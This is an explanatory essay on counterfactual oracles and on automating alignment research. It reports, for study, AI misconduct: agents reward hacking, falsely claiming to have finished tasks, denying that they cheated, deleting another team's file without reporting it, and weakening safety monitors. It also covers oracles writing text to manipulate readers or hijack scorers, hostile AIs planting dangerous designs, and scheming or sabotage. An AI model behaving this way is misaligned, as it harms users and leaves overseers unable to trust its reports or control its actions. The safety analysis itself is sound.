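After every erasure, people must do the work without the oracle, because otherwise there would be nothing to score its answer against. Suppose a research group asks each month for the best posts of the following year, and needs a month to absorb them. With a 1% erasure rate, it gets a year's worth of posts in a month 99 times out of 100. The other time, it has to spend the year writing them. On average, a year's worth of research takes

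0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 12 = 1.11 months

which is about 11 times faster than working unaided. With a 50% erasure rate it would take 6.5 months, and the group would work less than twice as fast. These figures assume that the predicted posts are as good as the real ones, which is generous.

A low erasure rate also produces very little training data. With one question a month, an erasure happens about once every eight years, and collecting a thousand scored answers would take more than 8,000 years. Developers would therefore have to train the oracle mostly on old posts, which people wrote without seeing its predictions, and use erasures to reward accurate predictions of new ones.

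People may not stick to the rules after an erasure. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that operators want to know the answers to all their questions, so they may ask again in different words. The oracle would then be learning from a world that its own answers had influenced, which the erasure was supposed to prevent.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, entered a design that would have made the unaided work easier. After an erasure, a person would answer the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and an automatic system would compare this answer with the hidden one. A commenter found that the oracle could answer every question with the same text, a convincing argument that the reader should repeat that text. The person would then repeat it, so the two answers would match perfectly. Hiding the answers to the smaller questions as well would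 prevent this, but the person would have to answer all of them alone. If each question led to three smaller ones, there would be 59,049 questions at the tenth level.

By late 2026, unaided work had also become harder to define. Mathematicians and programmers already rely heavily on AI, so an accurate forecast of next year's best posts would include many that an AI wrote or helped to write. The group could ban AI tools after an erasure, but the oracle would then predict what people with worse tools than the group's competitors would write, and the group would usually receive that prediction.

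### Messages from a hostile AI

The most serious objection to Wei Dai's entry is that a hostile AI might write some of the posts. Suppose an erasure happens, researchers carry on without the oracle, and eight months later somebody builds an AI that takes control of the forum. The AI knows that an oracle tried to predict this period, so it publishes a post that looks like excellent alignment research but contains a design for a copy of the AI. An accurate oracle predicts this post, so in the far more likely case that no erasure happens, researchers read it today and may build the hostile AI eight months early.

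The AI would have to do this for the sake of a world other than its own, since the post makes no difference in the world where the erasure happened. Decision theorists call this problem counterfactual mugging, and they disagree about whether a rational agent would make such a sacrifice. In a simple version, a stranger tosses a coin and it lands tails. He asks you for $100 and explains that if it had landed heads, he would have given you $10,000, provided he had predicted that you would pay on tails. An AI that would pay the $100 might also write the post.

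The oracle may have a reason to cooperate because the hostile AI could reward it, as in the "Consequentialist" entry. Here, the hostile AI could do so by making the winning posts match the hidden prediction.

Suppose that each year without the oracle carries a 1% chance that such an AI appears and sends a message. Each one-year forecast then has about a 1% chance of containing such a message, and a group that reads a new forecast every month faces a risk of about 11% in a calendar year. The risk per year's worth of research is no higher than if the group did the research slowly, but the slow route gives people time to notice a dangerous AI coming and stop it.

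Several entrants and commenters suggested remedies. One was to predict what would appear on a private forum open only to a safety team. This helps against an AI that can only write good posts, but not against one that can break into the forum or deceive its members.

Another entry would have the oracle forecast a whole collection of possible messages and let people ask only statistical questions about them. With enough random noise in the answers, changing one message would alter the probability of any answer by at most about 1%. If 10 messages out of 100 came from a hostile AI, together they could alter that probability by only about 10%. People could safely ask, for example, how many of the messages sound panicked. But a commenter pointed out that this restriction would rule out many of the most useful questions, and it would stop researchers from reading whole posts.

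The simplest remedy is to predict a shorter period. A hostile AI is less likely to appear within a week than within a year, and it would have to seize the forum and write its message before the week ended. But a forecast of next week's posts saves researchers at most a week.

### Chains of oracles

Short periods fail if oracles can pass messages to one another. In another contest entry, people promise that in a week they will write the most useful message they can to their past selves, and the oracle predicts that message. A commenter noticed that the message could include a prediction from an oracle asked next week, which could include a prediction from an oracle asked the week after. A hostile AI that appears in 20 years could send a message back along this chain, even though no single oracle predicts more than a week ahead.

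The discussion under the entry produced a remedy. Whenever an oracle that looks N days ahead has an erasure, everyone stops using oracles for N days. Each oracle predicts what happens after its own erasure, so its prediction covers a period when no other oracle is passing on messages. While there are no erasures, people can ask as many questions as they like. "Erasure insurance" could compensate customers who lose access during a pause.

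The remedy takes little oracle time from one careful group but much more from a whole industry. Suppose each group asks for a one-year forecast every month, with a 1% erasure rate. A single group has an erasure after about 100 months of use and then stops for 12, so it can use its oracle about 89% of the time. If 20 groups must all stop whenever one of them has an erasure, they get only about five months of use between pauses and can use their oracles about 29% of the time. With one-week forecasts, the pauses would hardly matter. In either case, a group that secretly kept using its oracle would gain an advantage and reopen the chain for everyone else.

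Even without a hostile AI, oracles at different laboratories can undo the benefit of erasure. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle predicts what would happen if its own answer were hidden but people read the other's. In the earlier company example, if people respond to whichever forecast they can see, each oracle would answer 4.2 plus 60% of the other's forecast. The only consistent answer is 10.5 for both, the same self-confirming number that erasure was supposed to avoid. If all the laboratories erased their answers to related questions together, both oracles would answer 6 again, but competitors would have to agree on which questions are related.

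### Attacking the scorer

Wei Dai noted that the oracle might produce text that attacks the model measuring similarity. Such models can give high scores to text that no person would call similar, so the oracle might learn to write nonsense that scores well. Researchers would notice the nonsense and learn nothing from it. It would be worse if the text exploited a flaw in the scoring software to take control of the computer during an erasure, when nobody is supposed to look at the output.

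Wei Dai suggested a simpler measure of similarity as a fallback. A program that counted shared phrases would be hard to hijack, but it would reward a post more for using the forum's favourite vocabulary than for reaching the right conclusion. A profit is much easier to score because it is a single number. Scoring more useful text takes more judgement, which probably makes the scorer easier to fool.

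### What the training produces

As with the low-bandwidth oracle, training may produce a system that pursues something other than the intended reward. A low-bandwidth oracle with this problem could still only choose from a fixed list of answers, but a counterfactual oracle could write any text.

When erasures are rare, an oracle that cares about later rewards can gain more from manipulation than from accuracy. Suppose an accurate answer earns 1 after an erasure and erasures happen 1% of the time, so accuracy is worth 0.01 on average. If a manipulative answer has a 2% chance of persuading readers to restart the oracle and give it a reward of 1, manipulation is worth about 0.02. The official reward rules this out because, without an erasure, the episode ends with zero before anyone reads the answer. But a trained system that also cared about later rewards would behave like a safe one in every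 erasure, where manipulation cannot work, so the training data would not distinguish the two.

Bengio and colleagues try to solve the problem without waiting for erasures. They would train a predictor on a fixed collection of data and never adjust it based on what happened after people read its answers. When asked about the effects of a published forecast, the predictor would treat the forecast as imposed from outside. If several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, a separate program would choose between them using written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the lower predicted probability of harm.

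This removes any direct reward for steering the world, and it doesn't require leaving people without answers. But Rubi and Johannes point out that historical data contain no cases where the oracle's own answer changed the outcome. A system trained on them could learn either to ignore its influence or to take it into account, and both would fit the data equally well. They expect a system that ignores all its effects on the world to be safest, but think it is unlikely to arise by default and do not know how to make it more likely. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors would be very rare among those that fit the data, since serious harm would need many coordinated errors. Their proof assumes that training does not happen to favour these rare predictors, and nobody has yet tested this on a powerful predictor.

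### Asking a language model instead

While discussing the contest, Wei Dai wondered whether it would be simpler to train an AI directly to imitate people's work. Language models already come close to this, because developers first train them to predict text written by people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how to use such a predictor safely. Conditioning means giving the model observations, usually in a prompt, and having it predict what would come next if they were real. For example, a user could supply the title and date of a future research paper and have the model write the rest.

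The wording of a request can greatly change the answer. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it replied that there was no single solution, which is what most documents with that title would say. When they framed the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model at least appeared to attempt a solution. They could not tell whether this was its best attempt or only a prediction of what such a report would say.

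It is also unclear whether a model asked for a paper from 2050 would forecast a real paper or produce the kind of fiction somebody might write today. GPT-3.5 seemed to produce fiction, and an earlier version often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 to be fake. Developers could train models on text in the order people wrote it, or label every document with its date and web address, so that a request for a future document would produce a forecast.

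The problem of a hostile author also arises here, even if no such author exists. If a user asks for text that people are very unlikely to write, the model may predict that an AI wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with chess. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 would have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a computer. GPT-3.5 ended an essay about the future of AI by attributing the essay to "an AI writer". If the model predicts that the most likely author is a hostile AI, it will write what it predicts a hostile AI would write, which could be dangerous even if the model itself is no more capable than a person.

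Bayes' theorem shows how quickly the risk grows. Let h be the probability, in the model's view, that a hostile AI already exists and would fake the requested text. Let r be the probability that people would produce it. If h is small, the chance that the author is hostile is about h / (h + r). With h at 0.1%, the results are:

| Chance that people would write the text | Chance that the author is hostile |
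|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99% |

These probabilities are invented, but they show why "a complete solution to alignment, published next week" is a bad request. They also undermine the plan to ask for a year of posts, absorb them and ask again. Hubinger and colleagues warn against giving a model's output back to it, because a year of research that appears overnight is much less likely than the same research appearing over a year. After several rounds, the model's input would contain good evidence that a powerful AI was involved.

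One possible remedy is to describe a world with less advanced AI. The prompt could include news reports that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make AI chips, while alignment researchers keep working. This makes it less likely that somebody builds a hostile AI later, but one could already exist and have faked the reports. Developers could instead train a model only on text from before powerful AI, but it would have less information to draw on. They could also remove AI-written text from the training data, though a hostile AI could still persuade people to write what it wanted.

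Hubinger and colleagues also consider recreating the counterfactual oracle. People would commit to ignoring the model's answer whenever a random number generator gave a certain result, and then ask the model to predict a world where that result came up. This is better than simply describing a world where people ignore a powerful predictor, because such a world is so odd that the model might infer that a hostile AI had taken over. But the model gets only a report of the random number, and may infer that somebody tampered with it. Other predictors would also still exist in that world. Hubinger and colleagues are therefore generally pessimistic about the method, and think the model probably has to predict a world with no powerful AI at all.

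They note that predicting the future is most dangerous when people most need help. If hostile AI is likely to appear, the prediction will probably contain that AI's work. Predicting is fairly safe if hostile AI is unlikely to appear, but people then have less need of help. A predictor reduces the danger only if people find requests that avoid this problem.

Their most practical suggestion is to ask for less. Users could start by requesting work that people would very probably produce, move gradually to less likely work, and stop as soon as the answers no longer improve. They could also request many separate pieces at once, each of which a person might plausibly finish within a few weeks. If each piece independently had a 0.1% chance of a hostile author, users could expect about one such piece in every thousand. This approach might produce several hundred small experiments and criticisms that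 researchers could check for themselves, but it would not produce a theory that needs ten years of continuous thought.

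## Answering alignment research questions

Researchers can also ask an oracle for its own best answer to a research question, instead of asking what people would have written. Its answer then doesn't need to reproduce human mistakes, but people must judge work that they might never have produced themselves. How well they can do this varies a great deal between questions.

### From finding bugs to designing an AI

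The table ranks five research questions by how easily the person asking can check the answer.

| Question | Example | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the bug or counterexample? | Which file lets a model know that it is taking a safety test? | Open the file |
| Does this result replicate? | Does a training method that works for chat also work for mathematics? | Run the experiment |
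| Which experiment should come next? | What should a team do in its first week on a new proposal? | Spend the week and see what the team learns |
| Is this safety argument sound? | Do five passed tests show that a model is safe to release? | Review the tests and everything they have in common |
| How can people build an aligned AI? | How should a developer train a superhuman AI so that it does what people intend? | No known way without taking the risk |

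*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes an AI agent that writes a test for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The agent names the file "scheming_test.py", and a model that sees the name can behave well until the test is over. A person might need days to find this mistake among thousands of files, but only seconds to confirm it once an oracle has identified the file. Counterexamples can also be hard to find but easy to check. If a developer claims that a model never lies about its work, one conversation in which it lies refutes the claim. As with theorems, people learn little when the oracle finds nothing.

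Replication takes more effort to check because somebody has to run the experiment. An oracle can save researchers time by writing the code or predicting the result, but running the experiment still takes the same amount of computation. Rerunning the code also confirms only that it produces the same number. If a model can detect the test from a file name, every replication will give the same falsely reassuring result.

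When the oracle proposes an experiment, checking its answer is no longer clearly easier than doing the work. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes a task in which a model reads a short alignment research proposal and writes a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment, which one person must be able to finish in about a week. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, acts as the expert critic and scores the plan from 0 to 100, where 50 represents the work of a median alignment researcher. An expert could read the plan in minutes but would learn only whether it looked sensible. Someone would have to spend the week running the experiment to find out what can be learned from it, and a team would have to run all ten of a set of candidates to confirm that it was the best. However, a bad proposal wastes only a week, so the risk of asking for one is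 acceptable.

Judging a safety argument is about as hard as making one, because the hard part is working out how the evidence fits together. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. The model then passes five tests, each of which would miss a scheming model 20% of the time and never flags a model that isn't scheming. If the tests fail independently, all five would miss a scheming model only about once in 3,000 times, and the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.008%. But suppose half of each test's misses have a single shared cause, such as the model recognising that it is being tested. All five then miss a scheming model about 10% of the time, and the chance that the model is scheming is still about 2.4%, roughly 300 times higher. Each test is as accurate as before, so a reviewer who examined them one at a time would not notice the problem.

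A design for an aligned superhuman AI is even harder to check. Researchers could try the design on a weaker system, but they would then need a safety argument to show that the results carry over. The only direct test is to give the superhuman AI a chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. The design would also be long, which would give a misaligned oracle plenty of room to hide a flaw.

People can ask the oracle for the weakest step in a safety argument, as in the "Plan Criticism" contest entry, instead of asking whether the argument is sound. This makes the answer easier to check. If the oracle replied "all five tests use the same file name", they could look at the tests themselves.

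### Sabotage and plausible mistakes

An oracle may give a wrong answer on purpose or by mistake. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith treats these as separate problems. He wants an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, because he thinks such an AI would be much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence and would help people build one. He also asks why an AI capable of this might still not produce good research.

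An AI that is scheming to gain power might sabotage alignment research or deliberately underperform. An AI with no such plan might still tell researchers what they want to hear, cheat on whatever measure they use, or produce work that nobody knows how to judge.

People can look for honest mistakes by examining the work itself or by considering where it came from, as when we trust a colleague's calculation partly because we know she is trying to get it right. A scheming AI undermines the second method because it can behave well whenever doing so would build trust, so people have to rely on examining the work. Carlsmith also considers undetected sabotage worse than an undetected mistake, because a saboteur picks the most damaging error.

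Carlsmith is most optimistic about research with a single number to improve, such as how often a model lies on a fixed set of questions. He is less optimistic about what he calls empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary biology or physics. Researchers have to interpret the results, but they can test an interpretation by predicting what another experiment will show. He is most worried about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include identifying new ways that AI could become dangerous and deciding whether a collection of tests adds up to a convincing case for safety. People have a poor record with this kind of question, as the long disagreements in philosophy and politics show.

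The division matches the ranking fairly well. Finding bugs and replicating results are empirical, proposing an experiment is partly empirical, and judging a safety argument is largely conceptual. Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first, then using large amounts of it to improve the methods for checking conceptual research. For example, AI researchers could run thousands of experiments on whether debates between AIs help people spot bad arguments. He is cautiously optimistic that this will be enough to produce an expert-level AI researcher without a major conceptual advance.

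Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic, even assuming that no AI is scheming. They argue that experiments that seem clear-cut involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous conversation. In science, later experiments usually correct bad judgements, but a developer who wrongly concludes that an AI is safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

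They also give several reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot than errors in human research. AIs make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as the revealing file name. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots. AIs can also produce more studies than anyone can compare, and may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow.

Training can also hide errors. Suppose a model makes 100 kinds of error and reviewers notice 90 of them. If developers train the model on the reviewers' ratings, it learns to avoid those 90. It makes far fewer errors, but the reviewers cannot see any that remain. This could happen to an oracle as easily as to an agent, because the process requires only answers and ratings.

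Carlsmith suggests three ways to do research with AIs that might scheme. Developers could use systems that lack the long-term goals scheming requires, as an episodic oracle is supposed to. They could find ways to detect and prevent scheming. Or they could use possible schemers only for work that people can check thoroughly. He says the last option "should scare us" and wants people to use it, if at all, only until they can rule out scheming. In 2025 he thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming, but that is harder to assume now that Mills's sources have described unreleased models that hide their reasoning.

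He also concedes that alignment research exposes an AI to dangerous subjects, including human psychology and computer security. Answering a question about a file name requires much less of this knowledge than producing a complete research strategy.

### Rogero and Greenblatt on AI that knows its own goals

Joe Rogero, who writes about AI risk, argued in 2025 that an AI able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to use for it. He was responding to a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, about AIs that surpass top human experts in AI research, safety research and philosophy. His argument has roughly five steps:

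1. Human instructions are full of conflicts and ambiguities. An AI cannot ask about all of them, so a good AI researcher must be able to work out how to reconcile competing aims.
2. An AI with this skill can apply it to its own aims. It will also have plenty of occasion to, since its job is to spend the equivalent of years thinking about what motivates AIs.
3. Its aims will differ from people's, because developers know how to train AI to be competent but not how to train it to be good.
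4. It will notice the difference and wonder why it should solve alignment for people.
5. With so much ability, and the speed and numbers of modern AI, it may be able to act on its own aims instead.

Rogero doubts that any AI could be capable enough to solve alignment but unable to defeat humanity or design a successor that could. Even if this version of Carlsmith's sweet spot existed, he would expect the leading developers to build more capable AIs without stopping there.

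Greenblatt agrees that AIs able to take over all safety research could also take over the world if they were misaligned. But he objects that Rogero assumes they will be misaligned without showing it. He thinks such AIs are reasonably likely not to scheme, even after they understand their own motives better, and that deliberate effort could improve the odds. Rogero answers that the assumption is part of the plan he is criticising, because anyone who could build a powerful AI without misaligned goals would not need its help with alignment.

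That answer is too quick, because it assumes all powerful AIs are equally hard to align. Greenblatt thinks that AIs only slightly better than top experts may be much easier to align than a vastly superhuman one, and that they could then help align it. Rogero sees no such difference, because he thinks nobody can give specific goals to any AI, weak or strong.

They also mean different things by "aligned". Rogero means an AI that fully shares human values and would still share them after reflecting on them. Greenblatt means an AI that reliably pursues the intended aims when people depend on it for safety research, which he considers a much weaker requirement. An AI could meet it without having any view of an ideal society.

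Greenblatt also thinks that weaker systems can help. He claims that AIs too weak to rebel could add a great deal of labour to aligning the first AIs capable of rebelling, though not that they could do all the research. Some might do useful work even if they knew they were misaligned, because people controlled what they could do. Rogero doubts that such progress would help much, because he thinks partial alignment makes a more capable AI basically no safer until people have very nearly solved the whole problem.

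Another commenter compared alignment to an excavation. More workers with shovels will finish the job sooner if the site is all sand, but if there is bedrock underneath, they will clear the sand and then get stuck. The commenter expected bedrock, meaning problems that need a breakthrough of genius.

The two writers disagree about whether expert-level AIs will have misaligned goals by default, how much alignment is enough, and whether partial progress is worth anything. No experiment has settled these questions, since none has involved an AI that could do all alignment research.

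Rogero's argument is a strong reason not to ask a bounded oracle to solve alignment as a whole, but a weak reason not to ask it which file contains a bug. An oracle that knows it is misaligned can act on its aims only through its answers. It can stay silent about a bug or point to an unimportant one, but if people ask it to design the next AI, it can put its own aims into the design.

### How well AI does research now

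Recent experiments are relevant to Greenblatt's claim that weaker systems can add labour. Bowkis and colleagues report that Anthropic's alignment team published work in 2025 in which AI agents generated test environments. By April 2026, agents were choosing and running their own experiments.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on a miniature version of a future problem, which is how people could train an AI that is smarter than they are. A small, weak model stands in for the people and supplies the training examples for a larger, stronger one. The score is the share of the gap in performance that the strong model recovers:

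PGR = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "result" is how well the strong model does after the weak model trains it, "weak" is how well the weak model does, and "ceiling" is the best the strong model could do. If the weak model got 60% of answers right and the ceiling were 80%, a PGR of 0.5 would mean the strong model got 70% right.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine AI agents had a shared forum, a place to run code and a server that scored their ideas. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, they reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

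Anthropic then tested the agents' two best methods, developed on chat tasks, on mathematics and coding tasks the agents had not worked on. One scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers applied the better method to Claude Sonnet 4 with their full-scale training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. These results show that a method can score almost perfectly on a small problem and help little elsewhere, so people need to replicate a result in the setting they care about. The Sonnet 4 trial tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method, so it does not show that such research is useless.

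A later paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), tested agents on faults closer to those in real products. Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce one of ten known problems, such as deception, flattery or giving in to users who try to bypass a model's safeguards. The agents' methods significantly reduced the problems they targeted. The improvements also appeared on a held-out benchmark, in longer test conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times the size of the one the agents had worked on. This is better evidence of useful alignment work than the April experiment provided. But the researchers had chosen the problems and the tests in advance, so the agents did not have to decide what else might be wrong with a model.

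Companies also use agents for everyday research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often its agents finish a task without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so the increase does not measure ability alone.

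Between August and October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running finished models. Code is often easy to test, so AI does not necessarily do well at tasks whose results people can check. These figures cover AI research in general, so they are weak evidence about alignment research. Even if an agent is honest, a researcher who gives it 100 tasks and gets 46 good results saves much less time if it takes hours to work out which 46 are good.

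### How often AI researchers cheat

The agents in Anthropic's April experiment also cheated. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a coding task, where the strong model had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent found that it could run the program and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. Developers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

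The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

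Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. The lowest rate is encouraging, but research programmes involve many tasks. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated independently at the same rate on 100 research tasks, it would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once. At Claude Fable 5.2's rate, the chance would be over 98%.

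AIs may be more likely to cheat or misreport their work on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. They also report that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Alignment research may well include problems with no solution, and people will not always know which ones they are.

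Asking a model whether it cheated does not help much. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on computer security tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

Agents also copy one another's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any work by teammates. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. On new problems, with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a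 cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had seen none.

### What this implies for a system that only answers

An oracle cannot take the actions that some of these cheats require, such as deleting another team's file or running a program to read off the answer. It also could not weaken safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, as two of OpenAI's internal coding agents did, according to an October incident report that EconoTimes describes. Restricting a system to answers removes these dangers whether or not its training has gone well.

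An oracle could cheat in other ways using only text. It could recommend a training method that always picks the most common answer, and the method would score well when people ran it. It could also write a convincing but false proof, or describe an incomplete solution as finished. The results from agents are a warning, although we cannot infer from them how often an oracle with different training would cheat.

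Some remedies are simple. Researchers can score the oracle's suggestions on tests it has never seen, and read the method as well as the result. Given Vaid's findings, they should also ask each question without showing the oracle earlier answers, since one accepted cheat could affect many later answers. Withholding earlier answers would not prevent cheating that starts without an example.

Agents' successes may overstate how useful an oracle would be. Anthropic found that its agents did much worse when researchers made them follow a fixed procedure. When left alone, they tried small experiments before committing to large ones. An oracle would have to suggest each experiment and wait for somebody to run it. If researchers ran four a day, the oracle would see only 20 results in the five days it took the agents to do their 800 hours of work.

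An oracle could make up for some of this by helping people choose which experiments to run. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tests models that only predict how well proposed changes to an AI system will work, so that researchers can use their limited computing time on the most promising ones. The test used more than 2,600 records of real experiments in nine research settings, which had taken over 171,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.

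The models ranked new experiments more accurately when given knowledge from past experiments in the same setting. The correlation between the predicted and actual order rose by 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. When agents ran several rounds of research with a fixed number of choices, this knowledge increased the best improvement they found by 15.8%, and knowledge from other settings increased it by 11.6%.

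A model that ranks experiments proposed by others is close to a low-bandwidth oracle, because its useful output is the ranking, and people can test the top choice by running it. A bad ranking wastes computing time. Across 13 models, adding knowledge from past experiments could improve the rankings more than switching models or letting them reason for longer. This is modest evidence against Yudkowsky's assumption that useful answers need an extremely capable system, since a weaker model with good records may rank experiments better than a stronger one without them.

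However, the nine settings covered training and running language models in general, and the paper presents outcome prediction as a way to sustain AI self-improvement. A team building a more powerful model can use an oracle to choose which experiment to run, just as a safety team can.

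## Checking whether a plan or action will cause harm

An oracle that can only veto actions is harder to misuse than one that ranks experiments. A person or an AI agent proposes an action, the oracle returns the probability that it will cause a specified harm, and a fixed rule blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. This check is called a guardrail.

For example, an AI agent that manages a company's computers might propose deleting old backups. If the oracle estimates a 3% chance of losing customer data and the company's limit is 1%, the software blocks the deletion. The oracle gives no argument that could persuade anyone, and it doesn't have to invent a plan. If judging a plan takes less ability than making one, Yudkowsky's claim that useful answers require a dangerous machine is weaker here.

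However, the oracle has to estimate the probability of harm from limited evidence, and even an honest estimate can be badly wrong about the one action that matters.

### Averaging the theories or heeding the worst

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award in 2018 and later founded LawZero, has worked on this problem with several groups of co-authors. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider an oracle that holds many theories about how the world works. It weights each theory by the evidence, using Bayes' rule:

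P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

Here τ is a theory and D is the data. P(τ) is the theory's prior, meaning its weight before any data, and P(D | τ) is how probable the data would be if the theory were true. The result is the theory's posterior, scaled so that all the posteriors add up to 1.

Bengio and his co-authors compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which one. The committee could average its members' estimates of harm, but the majority may be wrong. It could use the highest estimate, which can't be lower than the correct one, but then a single eccentric member could block everything. They therefore also consider how plausible each theory is. Their "cautious" theory is the one with the highest product of posterior and harm probability:

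τ̃ = argmax P(τ | D) × P(harm | action, τ)

The guardrail then uses this theory's harm probability as its estimate. Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Posterior | Harm probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The average harm probability is the sum of the products, 0.111. The cautious theory is C, so the cautious estimate is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.2, a guardrail that uses the average allows the action, while one that uses the cautious estimate blocks it.

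More evidence can reverse the guardrail's decision to block an action. If new data reduced C's posterior to 0.01 and raised the others to 0.66 and 0.33, the products would be 0.0066, 0.0165 and 0.009. B would then be the cautious theory, and its harm estimate of 0.05 would be low enough for the guardrail to allow the action.

The 2024 paper proves that after enough data, the cautious estimate is never lower than the true probability of harm. This requires three conditions:

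- The true theory is on the oracle's list, which may be infinitely long, and has a prior above zero.
- No two theories on the list make identical predictions about the data.
- The observations are independent and all come from the same source, like repeated rolls of one die.

Under these conditions, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior. The cautious theory's posterior multiplied by its harm probability is at least as high as the same product for the true theory. Since the cautious theory's posterior is no higher than the true theory's, its harm probability must be at least as high.

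We can't tell from the theorem how much data is enough. With the second set of numbers, C might still be true, in which case the guardrail would have allowed an action with a 90% chance of causing harm.

### When observations depend on earlier actions

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because what it sees depends on what it has done. The true theory may then never have the highest posterior, but its posterior is unlikely to fall far. For any small δ, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the posterior never drops below δ times the prior. For example, if the prior is 10% and δ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior never drops below 0.5%.

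A guardrail can therefore be safe if it takes every theory above that level seriously. A number called α determines how many theories it keeps. The oracle ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest harm probability among the theories it has kept. In the first example, α changes the result as follows:

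| α | Theories kept | Harm estimate | Verdict with a threshold of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A, B and C | 0.9 | Block |
| 0.2 | A and B | 0.05 | Allow |
| 0.5 | A | 0.01 | Allow |

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the guardrail has at least a 1 − δ probability of never underestimating harm, however long it runs. With three theories that start out equally likely, 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.017. With a million such theories, α must be below one in 20 million, so the guardrail has to consider theories that are almost certainly false. A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it also makes the guardrail block more actions.

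More data may not help if the true theory is missing from the list. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and an oracle that considers only two theories, that the coin is biased towards heads or that it is equally biased towards tails. As the tosses continue, the oracle will swing between near-certainty in one theory and in the other infinitely many times.

### The exploding slot machine

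The 2024 paper tests these rules in a simple game that imitates a business whose profits conflict with safety. An agent chooses among ten levers, each with its own pattern of ten yes-or-no features. A hidden rule determines which features add to the payout, and the oracle's theories are the 1,024 possible rules. Each payout also includes random noise. If a payout exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The limit is about the average payout of the best lever, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous.

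A game lasted at most 25 rounds and also ended if the guardrail rejected all ten levers. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting. They compared the cautious-theory rule, the α rule and a simple average of the theories with a "cheating" guardrail that knew the hidden rule.

With a small α, the agent rarely died but earned little, because the guardrail rejected almost everything. A large α led to frequent deaths. The extra risk earned more reward up to a point, but with a large α and a harm threshold of 10%, the agent often died too early to benefit. A medium α performed about as well as the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The cautious-theory rule also rejected nearly everything, though the game violated the rule's assumption that observations are independent.

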